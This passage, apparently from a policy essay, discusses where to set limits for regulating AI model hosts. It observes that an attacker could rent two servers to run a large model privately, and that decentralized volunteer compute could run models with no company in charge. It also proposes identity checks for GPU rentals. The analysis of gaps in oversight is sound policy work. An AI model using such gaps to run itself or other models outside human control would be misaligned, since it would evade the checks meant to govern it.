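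The limit for such a rule is hard to set. A high limit would exempt small hosts and still cover a company as large as Fireworks AI. But an attacker needs only two rented servers to run Kimi K3 privately, and the company renting them out may not host any models. Governments would have to require server rental companies to check the identity of customers who rent that many GPUs. Kryś and colleagues warned in 2025 that work on such checks was moving too slowly, and that networks of volunteers' computers might eventually run large models with no company in charge.
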